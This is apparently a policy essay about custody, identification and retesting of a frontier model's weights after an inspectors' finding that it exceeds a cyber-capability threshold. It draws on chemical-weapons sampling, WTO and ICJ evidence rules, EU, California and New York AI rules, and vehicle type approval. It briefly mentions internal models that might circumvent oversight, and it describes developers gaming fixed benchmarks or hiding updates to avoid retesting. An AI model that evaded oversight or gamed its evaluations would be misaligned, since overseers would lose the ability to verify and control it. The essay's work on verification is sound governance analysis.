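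Anthropic then gave UK AISI a newer checkpoint. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. UK AISI warned that later iterations of the same model can change its estimates. But it identified this version only as "a newer checkpoint", so "UK AISI's result for Mythos Preview" could refer to either checkpoint's result.

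The results on "The Last Ones" are weak evidence that the two checkpoints differ. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, the newer checkpoint would have got at least six of them about 18% of the time. Its success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. If someone has kept both checkpoints, UK AISI could test whether they differ by running each many more times.

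A distinct label at least prevents confusion. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues call their pre-release snapshot "Claude Opus 4.5 Preview" to distinguish it from the Opus 4.5 that customers got, though outsiders still can't trace that label to a file.

### Samples under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons inspectors have had to defend their evidence against hostile governments for decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, staff of the inspected state or plant normally take the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspected state may keep a portion or a duplicate. The inspectors analyse the sample on site where they can. If they need to send it away, at least two laboratories designated by the OPCW, the treaty's organisation, must analyse it.

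The OPCW seals the samples and tracks them on their way to the laboratories. It sends control samples with them, some clean and some containing a known chemical, without telling the laboratories which are which. A laboratory must pass regular proficiency tests to stay on the list.

The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, Syria, in April 2017 shows what happens when this procedure cannot be followed. OPCW investigators could not safely reach the town, so other people collected the samples, and the investigators acknowledged that they lacked a complete chain of custody. Russia cited the incomplete chain to attack their conclusions. But samples that the Syrian government itself supplied also contained sarin, which made it much harder to argue that the government's opponents had tampered with the evidence.

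The inspected state's right to a duplicate would work even better for Model X. Two portions of soil are never quite the same, while two copies of a weights file are identical and a digest proves it. The blind controls could carry over too. Each laboratory would receive Model X together with a weaker model and one known to exceed the cyber threshold, all under neutral labels. A laboratory that scored the known models wrongly would lose credibility on Model X. (The organisers would have to stop the models from giving away their names, since many will do so when asked.)

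The analogy fails because the two samples are not equally dangerous. A few millilitres of contaminated soil extract can't arm a country, but one copy of the weights contains everything that makes Model X dangerous. Sending the weights to two laboratories gives thieves two more places to steal them from.

Theft of a model is also harder to notice than theft of nuclear material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how nuclear plants send the International Atomic Energy Agency an itemised list of their nuclear material, which the agency uses to work out whether any is missing. A thief who copies Model X leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would not reveal the theft.

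The laboratories also have a harder question to answer than a chemist does. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, points out that a chemist asks whether a substance is present, while an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Because tools and settings affect the score, both laboratories would have to use the recorded test configuration first and report results from any stronger configuration separately.

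### Who should hold the reference copy

Once both sides have signed the digest, a custodian can't pass off other weights as the tested ones, but it can still fail to produce the right file. The choice of custodian therefore depends mostly on weighing the risk of loss against the risk of theft.

Leaving the copy with the developer, under the inspectors' seal, adds the least risk of theft because the developer already holds the weights. But the developer may want the copy to disappear, and a fire or a failed drive just before a hearing would be hard to tell from sabotage.

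An outside evaluator would have no reason to lose a copy of the model that supports its own finding, and it could repeat the test at any time. But few developers of closed models would let an outside evaluator keep a copy, particularly one that works for a rival government. An evaluator that had concluded Model X was safe might also have reasons to avoid a retest.

A treaty body is more neutral. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an illustrative text for banning artificial superintelligence, would create an international agency with the right to request checkpoints, including the final model, from the larger permitted training runs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 33 arms-control treaties and found that multilateral ones used inspectors from an institution about ten times as often as bilateral ones did. They think a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss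 as political.

However, such an agency would collect the models of many countries in one place, making it an exceptional target for spies. It might also struggle to hire people who can protect the models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

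The parties could instead split the encryption key. Let *K* be the key, written as a number below a large prime *p*. The two sides generate another random number *a* in secure hardware and define

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax* (mod *p*).

The developer gets the share *f*(1), the inspectors *f*(2) and the treaty body *f*(3). The shares are points on a straight line, and any two of them determine the line. The developer and the inspectors, for example, can recover the key as *K* = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2) (mod *p*). A single share is compatible with every possible key, so a thief who has only one learns nothing about the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method in 1979.

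The encrypted file can be stored in many places because it is useless without the key. Suppose that over ten years each custodian has a 10% chance of having its copy or share of the key stolen and a 10% chance of losing it, and that these events are independent.

| Arrangement | A thief can open the copy | The parties cannot open the copy |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 10% | 10% |
| Two custodians, each with a full copy | 19% | 1% |
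| Key in two shares, both needed | 1% | 19% |
| Key in three shares, any two needed | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The three-share arrangement reduces both risks. The percentages are illustrative, and in a real dispute the losses would not be independent. If a key has two shares and both are needed, the home state can order the developer to withhold its share when the inspectors need it. With three shares, the inspectors and the treaty body can use the key without the developer.

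That may be more than the home state will accept. A compromise is to let any two holders open the copy, but only inside secure hardware that runs the agreed test and never releases the weights. The holders should not assemble the key anywhere else, because opening the copy even once on an ordinary computer would undo the protection.

Splitting the key also makes disposal easier. Nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone, but if two of the three holders destroy their shares, the remaining encrypted copies become unreadable. This works only if those holders kept no other copies of their shares and the cipher stays secure.

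### Whether the model will still exist

International disputes move slowly compared with AI products. The International Court of Justice ruled on Albania's responsibility in its first contentious case, *Corfu Channel*, about two and a half years after the events. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to their number. Storing them costs little. The company has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as it exists.

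This would help in a dispute about a released version, but the promise may not cover a checkpoint that outside testers saw before release. Many of the internal snapshots behind the highest scores in Anthropic's system cards may also fall outside it, unless the company used them widely in-house. The promise also does not give outsiders any right to test what Anthropic keeps. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi repeats another objection, that the weights could disappear if the company does, and suggests that Anthropic commit to having someone else take them over.

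A model can remain accessible after it is retired. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying subscribers can still use the model and that others can request it through the API. The company has not promised this for its other models.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must keep their model documentation, which covers the model's name, version, release date, architecture and size, for at least ten years after the model's release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of the models with the greatest risks must also keep detailed safety records for ten years and reports of serious incidents for five.

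None of these duties covers the weights. In 2035 a regulator could still read which version a developer tested and what it scored, but might have no model left to test. An agreement about Model X would need its own rule requiring the weights to be kept from the day of the finding until any dispute about the finding has ended.

The inspectors would also have to preserve what they need to run the weights, because software written for today's chips may not run on the hardware of 2035. They should store the serving software, the scaffold and a copy of the simulated network alongside the weights, and check every year or two that everything still starts.

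### Who has to prove identity

Even with good custody, some disputes will reach a tribunal with evidence missing, and the tribunal will need a rule about who loses when a fact stays unproven. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a clear rule: in *US — Wool Shirts and Blouses* (1997), its Appellate Body held that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, whether complainant or defendant. Once a party has produced enough evidence to raise a presumption, the other side loses unless it rebuts that presumption.

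For Model X, this would split the burden of proof. The inspectors say they tested the declared release version, so they have to prove it. A digest signed by both sides and an unbroken log should be enough to raise the presumption. The home state says the developer has since replaced that version. The state should have to prove this because it is a new factual claim and the evidence is on the developer's servers. If it succeeds, the finding about the tested weights still stands, but the inspectors would have to show separately that it applies to the new version.

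The home state might instead say nothing about a replacement and refuse access. *Corfu Channel* involved a similar imbalance in access to evidence. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain had no direct proof that Albania knew about the minefield, and any evidence of what Albanian officials knew was in Albania.

In its 1949 judgment, the Court held that Albania's control of its territory did not by itself shift the burden of proof. But the Court said that because such control often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, it should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts found that its lookouts would have seen anyone laying the mines. The Court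 concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

By the same reasoning, the inspectors of Model X could not win just by pointing out that the developer controls the servers. They would need several facts that support the same conclusion. For example, they would have a strong case that the tested version is still running if frequent drift checks had found no change in the service since the test, the current service scored the same on new cyber tasks, and the developer had announced no update. A single match or mismatch from a behavioural test would fall well short of the Court's standard.

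### When a state refuses access

A tribunal may also draw an adverse inference, meaning that it treats a party's refusal to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would hurt that party. In *Canada — Aircraft* (1999), a WTO panel declined to draw one after Canada refused to give it details of a financing deal. The Appellate Body let that decision stand but said it might well have decided otherwise, and it confirmed that panels have the power to draw such inferences. It added that an adverse inference must follow reasonably from the facts and is not a punishment. In *US — Wheat Gluten* (2000), the Appellate Body treated a refusal as an important fact that a panel must weigh together with all the others.

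How much a refusal reveals depends on how often an innocent state would refuse too. Imagine a tribunal that considers it equally likely that the developer kept the tested checkpoint in service or replaced it. A state that is hiding the old checkpoint would refuse access 90% of the time, and an honest state would refuse 60% of the time to protect its secrets. After a refusal, the probability that the old checkpoint is still running is

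0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

That is barely more than the 50% the tribunal started with. Suppose the inspectors instead offer a check that protects the weights, which an honest state would refuse only 10% of the time. The probability after a refusal then rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. Inspectors who want a refusal to count as evidence should therefore first make an offer that an honest state could accept.

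The home state can reasonably reply that weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets and that the inspectors may include citizens of rival powers. If the inspectors are right that Model X can break into defended networks, that is another reason to keep the weights where they are. The law gives this argument some support. The WTO's main agreement on trade in goods does not require a member to disclose information if the member considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. In *Corfu Channel* itself, Britain withheld certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the events showed.

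This reply justifies refusing to hand over a copy, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse every other check, since the state could let the inspectors compare digests in secure hardware on its own territory or watch a rerun in a sealed room. If it distrusts the inspectors' equipment, it can propose its own method or a third country's experts. A tribunal should ask what the state offered in place of the weights. It should draw little or no adverse inference against a state that proposed a workable alternative, while a state that rejected every method and proposed none can rely only on a general claim of secrecy.

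The agreement could settle much of this in advance by attaching consequences to refusal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* lets the agency deny permission for a training run if it does not get enough access to the data, and the agency does not have to prove what the data contain. A similar clause for Model X could keep a finding in force until the developer allows an agreed identity check. If the sealed copy disappears, whoever had custody should bear the consequences. The finding would stand if the developer lost the copy, but if the inspectors lost it, they would have to repeat the test before relying on a result that the home state disputes.

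The draft treaty gives an accused state five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to open a suspected site once the agency calls for an inspection. A developer could load different weights onto its servers in much less time. When inspectors first raise the dispute, before they argue about access, they should therefore ask for an immediate digest of the running weights and an order to preserve the logs.

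## When a finding covers successors and derivatives under AI rules

If that digest shows that the developer has replaced the tested version of Model X, the finding still holds for the old weights. The inspectors need to know whether the finding also applies to the new version and to models that others have made from the old one. No treaty covers this, but the EU, California and New York have each decided when a changed AI model needs fresh scrutiny.

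### Why "above" lasts longer than "below"

Developers usually want each version of a model to be at least as capable as the last, so if Model X exceeded the cyber threshold, its successor probably does too. If Model X fell short, the finding becomes less reliable over time, because even a small gain could take the next version over the threshold.

Suppose each new version's gain on the cyber test is normally distributed, with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 5 points. If Model X is 5 points above the threshold, its successor has a 98% chance of also being above it. If Model X is 5 points below, its successor has only a 50% chance of also being below, and the version after that has a 24% chance.

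DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored more than twice as high as R1 on the Cybench hacking test (35.5% against 16.7%). If the threshold were 25%, a finding that R1 was below it would be correct, but applying that finding to R1-0528 would be wrong. Scores can also fall between versions. The released o3 did worse on FrontierMath than the preview, perhaps mostly because of a smaller computing budget. A finding that a model is above a threshold therefore justifies presuming that its successor is too, but the developer should be able to disprove this.

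The consequences of a wrong presumption also matter. If the inspectors wrongly presume that a new version is above the threshold, the developer has to pay for a test and perhaps delay a release. If they wrongly presume that it is below, the developer may sell a dangerous model before anyone checks it. Even a few weeks' delay can be expensive when competitors keep releasing new models, so the agreement should guarantee a quick test.

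This argument concerns the weights. A finding about a deployed system can become outdated overnight if the developer adds or loosens a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier.

### Distilled, weakened and restored versions

A small student model distilled from Model X will probably be weaker than its teacher. If students lose 5 points on average, the percentages swap. A student of a model 5 points above the threshold has only a 50% chance of exceeding it, while a student of a model 5 points below has a 98% chance of staying below. The 98% figure applies only if the student learned solely from Model X, and a company that also trained it on exploit code could get a very different result. For a student, the case for presuming "above" therefore depends mostly on the consequences of mistakes.

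A smaller or cheaper model can still be dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. The shared rating may partly be a precaution, and it does not show that the three are equally capable.

A developer might claim to have removed the dangerous capability. If it only trained Model X to refuse cyber requests, the finding about the weights still applies, since someone with the weights can undo the refusals. If it tried to make the model forget how to write exploits, the inspectors should test the new version as they would any model that someone says is below the threshold, including by fine-tuning it on a small set of exploits to see whether the ability returns.

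A developer can restore an older checkpoint after releasing a newer one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Suppose the developer of Model X does this after inspectors find the newer checkpoint above the threshold. That finding is weak evidence about the older checkpoint, which may never have had the ability. A presumption should therefore follow the order of training, not the order of release.

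If the inspectors tested the earlier checkpoint, their finding applies again once the digest matches and the rest of the configuration is the same. An old "below" finding may still need review, because a better scaffold can draw more capability from the same weights a year later.

### The EU's rule for a developer's own changes

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

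The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a changed model is still the same model. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Anything the developer or someone working for it later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. The Commission therefore treats every checkpoint of Model X since that run as the same model, including quantized copies and versions with new post-training. The rule is harder to apply to a student model that starts from random weights, since it may have a large pre-training run of its own.

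A developer therefore can't escape its duties by giving a new version a new name. But a test of one version does not automatically count for the others. The developer has to keep assessing risks throughout the model's lifecycle and keep its documentation up to date.

The guidelines also treat "above" and "below" differently. A developer whose model passes the 10²⁵ line can try to show that the model lacks such advanced capabilities. The developer bears the burden of proof and must keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides. It can't cite safeguards as evidence, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks. If the Commission accepts the evidence, the developer must notify it again if any of the underlying facts changes substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

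The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. The developer must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. In practice, a finding that a model is above the systemic-risk threshold stands until the developer disproves it, while a finding that it is below holds only as long as the facts stay the same.

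The EU's Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, so a model can drop out of the class just because newer models have overtaken it. That would not suit the Model X agreement, because if Model X can break into a defended network, it can still do so after better models appear.

### The one-third rule for other companies

When another company modifies a model, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

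Suppose the developer trained Model X with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is then a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁵. A company that fine-tunes Model X on hacking tasks with 10²⁴ operations reaches only a twentieth of the threshold, whatever abilities the training adds. Two companies could fine-tune the model one after the other with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations each, and neither would cross the threshold.

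The line changes if the company does not know how much computation went into the original and cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, it becomes a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A fine-tune with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would cross this line but fall well short of the ordinary one. The developer of Model X could therefore change other companies' legal position by publishing or withholding the amount of computation it used.

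A company whose changes to a model of this class pass the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties for systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model has advanced capabilities because the original did. An "above" finding therefore extends to derivatives, but only to those that have changed most. A lightly tuned copy is more likely to have kept Model X's abilities, yet its maker normally has no such duties.

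The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and that training computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. Because the one-third threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that a small fine-tune had changed the risk significantly. If a customer fine-tunes Model X through the developer's own service, the developer may count as the modifier because it controls the weights.

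Distillation offers another way to stay under a compute threshold. The student's maker must count the computation that trains the student and the computation that generates any private training data, but not the computation that trained the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens for a student with 20 billion parameters. Writing them takes about 2 × 10²³ operations. Training the student on them takes about

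6 × (20 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³.

The student's total of 3.2 × 10²³ floating-point operations is about a thirtieth of the systemic-risk threshold, however capable the teacher is. The Commission can still designate the student as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities, but someone would first have to discover them. The maker of a merged model, by contrast, has to include the computation behind all the weights it combines.

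### Safe reference models in the Code of Practice

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer rely partly on an earlier assessment when it releases a similar model. In the Code, "model" means a single version when used in a comparison, but in a risk assessment it means all the versions that contribute to the risk, including the most advanced, those with the fewest safeguards and those in wide use.

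The comparison starts from a "safe reference model". A version can serve as the reference for a particular risk, such as cyberattack, if it meets three conditions:

- The developer released it before the Code appeared, or has completed a full assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. For another company's model, this means having everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights.
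- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the risks are unacceptable.

A new version is then "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests against the reference:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new version could cause this kind of harm.
- The new version scores no higher on the relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
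- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty. In return, it can skip independent outside evaluation for that risk.

These tests suit a finding that a model is below a capability threshold, because they extend reassurance only to a version that seems no more capable. But a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has fully assessed it, and quick benchmarks may miss a new ability. A model whose risk is judged acceptable may also be above the threshold, since a very capable model with strong safeguards may pose an acceptable risk.

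Small allowances could also add up if each approved version became the reference for the next. With a threshold of 60 and a first reference that scores 55, an allowance of one point per version would let the sixth new version score 61. It is unclear whether the Code prevents this, because it requires a full assessment for a reference model but lets a "similarly safe" version complete that assessment with some parts left out. An agreement could prevent it by requiring every version to be compared with the last one that inspectors fully tested.

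If a reference model loses its status, for example because inspectors find it more dangerous than the developer had thought, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. A developer that updated its model as often as DeepSeek updated `deepseek-chat` would release about three more versions in that time.

The Code is stricter about deliberate changes. A developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds. Further post-training, new tools, more computation at run time or better evaluation methods can provide such grounds. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must update the report and complete a full assessment before releasing the change, though it can reuse any parts that still apply. Adding web search to an existing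 model could require this.

Under the Code of Practice, the developer itself judges whether a change is material, but its report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case would no longer hold. The inspectors of Model X could likewise make their "below" finding valid only until the developer changes the weights, adds tools or raises the token limit.

### California and New York

The two US states rely mainly on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026 and covers "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. If the developer of Model X used 6 × 10²⁵ operations at first and later added 5 × 10²⁵, the model would come under the law without a new pre-training run.

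Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. A large developer can choose a lenient test, but the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to follow its own framework.

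A developer does not have to publish a report on a successor it uses only in-house. Instead, large developers summarize any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summaries to a state office, by default every three months.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which the legislature passed in 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, has the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law and also leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" to the developer's framework.

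The original New York law also covered models that developers had distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B* defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one (the student) with similar or equivalent capabilities. The law did not apply to students whose computation cost $5 million or less, but it could have covered a capable student of Model X trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A regulator might have had to test the student to find out whether its capabilities were similar enough to Model X's. The amendment removed the distillation clause. In both New York and California, a student now counts as a frontier model only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations.

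Most fine-tuning by other companies also falls outside both laws. On the most natural reading, a "frontier developer" must itself use, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company that downloads Model X and fine-tunes it with 10²⁴ does not qualify. A 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, would have gone further by requiring developers to report safety incidents involving derivatives in their custody, control or possession. It would not have covered copies that strangers had downloaded and changed.

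California's definitions may still change. The state's Department of Technology must review them every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. The department can only recommend changes. Lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

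### Company frameworks

The companies' own policies matter because the state laws leave so much to developers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A system that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A "Critical" finding can therefore affect checkpoints that customers never see. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses both SB 53 and the AI Act, covers the models OpenAI has released, as well as some internal models because they might circumvent oversight.

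Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires Risk Reports and sets procedures for their timing and outside review. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, less than five months after version 3.0, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a substantial update. The first version had set capability levels and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the matching safeguards in place in time. If a developer reports that a model is below one of the developer's own thresholds, the report should name both the policy version and the model version so that later readers can tell whether the model or the threshold changed.

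### Triggers for a new test

Abraham and Bucknall object that laws and codes rely on terms such as "material change" without tying them to measurable behaviour. They propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of tests, or a new dangerous capability | Carry out a full new evaluation |
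| Drift | A large enough change in behavioural fingerprints across many prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, inference budget or tokenizer | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

The capability trigger is the most relevant to Model X, but somebody has to test the new version to know whether it applies. The inspectors could run a short screening test on every update and run the full test only when the score changes enough. The closer the last score was to the threshold, the smaller the change that should prompt a full test. With a threshold of 60, a 3-point gain is decisive if the last score was 58 but hardly matters if it was 30.

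Drift does not reliably indicate capability, but it can reveal changes that the developer has not reported. If an unexplained change appears in a model just below the threshold, the inspectors should repeat the cyber test, because they could not learn from updated documentation whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The component trigger catches changes that can raise a score while the weights stay the same, such as web search or a larger inference budget. But components can change too often for the inspectors to run a full test each time. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code changed six times in under seven weeks. The list of triggers also omits changes to the weights, so under the proposal a newly trained checkpoint needs a full evaluation only if its capabilities or refusals shift enough. An agreement should therefore add any change in the weights digest to the list.

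Developers can also game a fixed set of tests by optimising for the chosen benchmarks while the model changes in other ways, as Abraham and Bucknall accept. They suggest rotating the tests or giving secret ones to qualified outsiders, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### Four rules for an agreement

An agreement about Model X could limit each finding to the exact version that the inspectors tested, or extend it to the whole model family. It could presume that later models exceed the threshold if Model X did, and let their makers rebut that presumption. Or it could keep a finding in force until a listed change requires a new test. The table shows how each rule would treat three cases.

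| Case | Exact version only | Whole family | Rebuttable presumption | Re-test on listed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X was above, and the developer retrains it slightly | No finding | Above | Above until disproved | New test |
| Model X was below, and the developer retrains it slightly | No finding | Below | No finding | New test |
| Model X was above, and a stranger publishes a fine-tuned copy | No finding | Above | Above until disproved | New test, if anyone reports the copy |

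Limiting a finding to the exact version avoids arguments about similarity, because comparing digests shows whether the weights are the same. But a developer could escape an "above" finding by training the model for another hour. The rule would also require a lot of testing. The Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most systemic risk evaluations. At that rate, testing the ten releases under `deepseek-chat` in nineteen months would have taken one team 200 business days, about half its working time. Testing every derivative of a popular open model would be impossible.

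A finding for the whole family requires few tests, but it gives each side a reason to test whichever member helps its case. The developer would offer an early, weak checkpoint and claim that a finding below the threshold covered everything that followed. If the weights were public, a rival could fine-tune a copy on hacking tasks until it passed the threshold, then demand restrictions on the whole family, which would also restrict harmless relatives such as a small translation model. The parties would have to prove descent in every contested case, which is hardest for distilled models.

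The rebuttable presumption fits the difference between "above" and "below" much better. Slight retraining does not erase an "above" finding, and the maker of a harmless derivative can clear it by testing it. That maker must pay for the test, which a large developer could easily afford but a university group might not. Inspectors could abuse the rule by taking months to review each rebuttal, and a developer could abuse it by submitting a weak test or a checkpoint chosen because it passed. The agreement should set a deadline for the review and a minimum standard for the test, and it might pay for small makers' tests.

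A model found to be below a capability threshold needs re-testing after any listed change. Suppose a developer updates its model 20 times a year, and a one-day screening test flags five of the updates for a 20-day evaluation. Inspectors would spend 120 days on the model, instead of the 400 needed to fully evaluate every update. This works only if the developer reports its changes honestly and the screening test catches the important gains. A developer could hide a change or spread it over several updates, and inspectors could use a trivial prompt edit as a pretext to demand access to the weights. A short list of exempt changes would limit such pretexts, but the parties would have to keep revising it.

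An agreement can combine the presumption with the re-testing rule. It would presume "above" until somebody disproves it and accept "below" only until a listed change occurs. The parties should count changes from the last version that the inspectors fully tested, with its digest on record, so that several small updates cannot add up unnoticed.

Open-weight derivatives would still be hard to cover. A stranger who fine-tunes Model X and uploads the result will not keep a change log or rebut a presumption, and the developer can neither recall the copy nor control what it is trained on. The agreement could put duties on the websites that host derivatives and the companies that sell access to them, such as labelling each known derivative of an "above" model, but these duties would not reach private copies.

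The inspectors therefore have to consider derivatives before the developer publishes the weights. Under the Code of Practice, developers should already try as hard to bring out a model's capabilities as realistic attackers would. For instance, the inspectors could fine-tune Model X on hacking tasks with 10²⁴ operations. If the model still fell below the threshold, they would have some evidence that derivatives made with similar data and effort would too. That evidence would weaken as computation became cheaper and training methods improved, and by then the developer could no longer withdraw the weights.

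## How vehicle, security and medical-device approvals treat changed products

A "below" finding that lasts until a listed change occurs works much like a product approval. An approval certifies that a car, a firewall or a medical device stays within set limits, but the manufacturer keeps changing the product afterwards. Regulators can't repeat every test after every change, so they have rules for which new versions an old approval covers.

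### Vehicle type approval

The 1958 Geneva agreement on vehicles lets its member countries rely on one another's tests. Under the text published by the United Nations (2016), a manufacturer submits a type of vehicle or part, with drawings and a detailed description, to the authority of one member country. It can't submit the same type to several authorities and choose the most favorable decision. If the type passes, the manufacturer certifies that every vehicle it sells is identical to the approved product. Other members that apply the same regulation must accept the approval without testing the vehicle again.

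A vehicle type can include several variants, so the authority tests the one it expects to do worst and records its reasons. For a dangerous capability, the equivalent would be to test the strongest checkpoint in its strongest configuration. Anthropic reports highest scores for a similar purpose, but those scores can combine results from several checkpoints, whereas a vehicle authority tests an identified vehicle.

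The manufacturer must report any change to the recorded description without delay, and the country that issued the approval decides how to treat it. If the type still complies and the change is unlikely to appreciably harm safety or the environment, the country makes a "revision" and reissues the affected pages. If the change requires further tests, the country grants an "extension" of the old approval under a new extension number. It can also decide that the vehicle needs a new approval. The number `E4*58R00/00*0004*02`, for example, identifies the second extension of the Netherlands' fourth approval under the original version of Regulation No. 58. By contrast, readers cannot tell from the name "Fable 5" how often Anthropic has changed the system.

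If another member finds that vehicles on sale don't match the approved type, it informs the country that issued the approval, which must get the fault corrected. If the vehicles don't meet a technical requirement and the fault remains after three months, or six if no member objects to an extension, the issuing country must withdraw the approval, at least temporarily. Other members may ban sales in the meantime. If members disagree about how to interpret a regulation and can't resolve the disagreement themselves, a working party of the UN's vehicle forum considers it.

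### An identification number for approved software

*UN Regulation No. 156*, which took effect in January 2021, adapts this system to software updates. It provides for an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of another UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* explains that software relevant to the steering approval, which falls under Regulation No. 79, has an RX79SWIN. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. Manufacturers that do not store it in the car must instead declare the software versions to the authority. In both cases, they must protect the identifiers against unauthorised changes.

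For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions before and after every update, along with hashes or other data for checking their integrity. The manufacturer has to change the RXSWIN only if an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run slightly different code, and the register shows which versions the number covers.

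Model X could use both kinds of identifier. Each API reply would carry an approval number, and a register would list every weights digest and manifest the inspectors had accepted under that number. The developer could fix a server fault without applying for a new number, and the inspectors could still see exactly what had changed. But like any label a provider writes, the number would be worth little unless somebody checked it against the running service.

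Before an update, the manufacturer must assess whether the existing test results still cover the vehicle and whether the update adds or enables a function that was absent or switched off at approval. A similar rule for Model X would apply if its developer turned on a web search tool it had built months earlier. The manufacturer makes this assessment itself, but it must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance or the required documents. The authority can accept the modification or ask for another test report. It also certifies the manufacturer's process for managing updates, for up to three years at a time, and may check it at any point.

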